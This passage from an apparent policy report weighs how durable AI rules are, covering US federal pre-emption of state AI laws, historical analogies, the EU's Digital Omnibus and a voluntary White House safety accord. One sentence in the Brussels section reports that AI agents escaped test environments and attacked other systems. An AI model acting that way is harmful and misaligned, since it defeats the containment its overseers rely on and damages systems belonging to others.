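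A Senate draft from September would go further on safety. It would require companies to design their models to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe ones, as Stan reports, but it too would override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

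Pre-emption had different results in three of the older disputes. Disagreement over it helped defeat the federal bill on recombinant DNA, while Congress overrode Vermont's GM food labels soon after they took effect. California's nuclear ban survived because the state based it on cost instead of safety. A state might similarly defend its AI rules as consumer protection, though courts might not agree.

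Vermont's experience is most worrying for Illinois, whose audits have not begun. If Congress had a 5 per cent chance of overriding the state laws each year, the laws would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. At 10 per cent a year, that chance would fall to about 35 per cent. But advocates might welcome pre-emption if the federal law were stricter than the state laws it replaced.

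### Brussels and the White House

The EU's powers should be harder to remove because EU laws change slowly, as the rules on GM crops show. The AI rules also fall largely on American companies, as the GM rules did. But Europeans would notice if the Commission took away a popular AI model.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change was to delay the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, Merve Hickok, who runs a campaign group on AI policy, said the package would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU". The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on time in August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

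The effect of those powers will depend on how the Commission uses them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Some lawyers think a research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If they are right, the law could last for decades without covering the incidents that worry safety advocates most.

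The White House accord is the easiest of the five measures to abandon. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is voluntary, without even the threat of lost grants that backs the NIH guidelines. Presidents also undo each other's policies, as Trump did when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The accord's best chance of a lasting effect is probably that companies find the new safety teams useful enough to keep.
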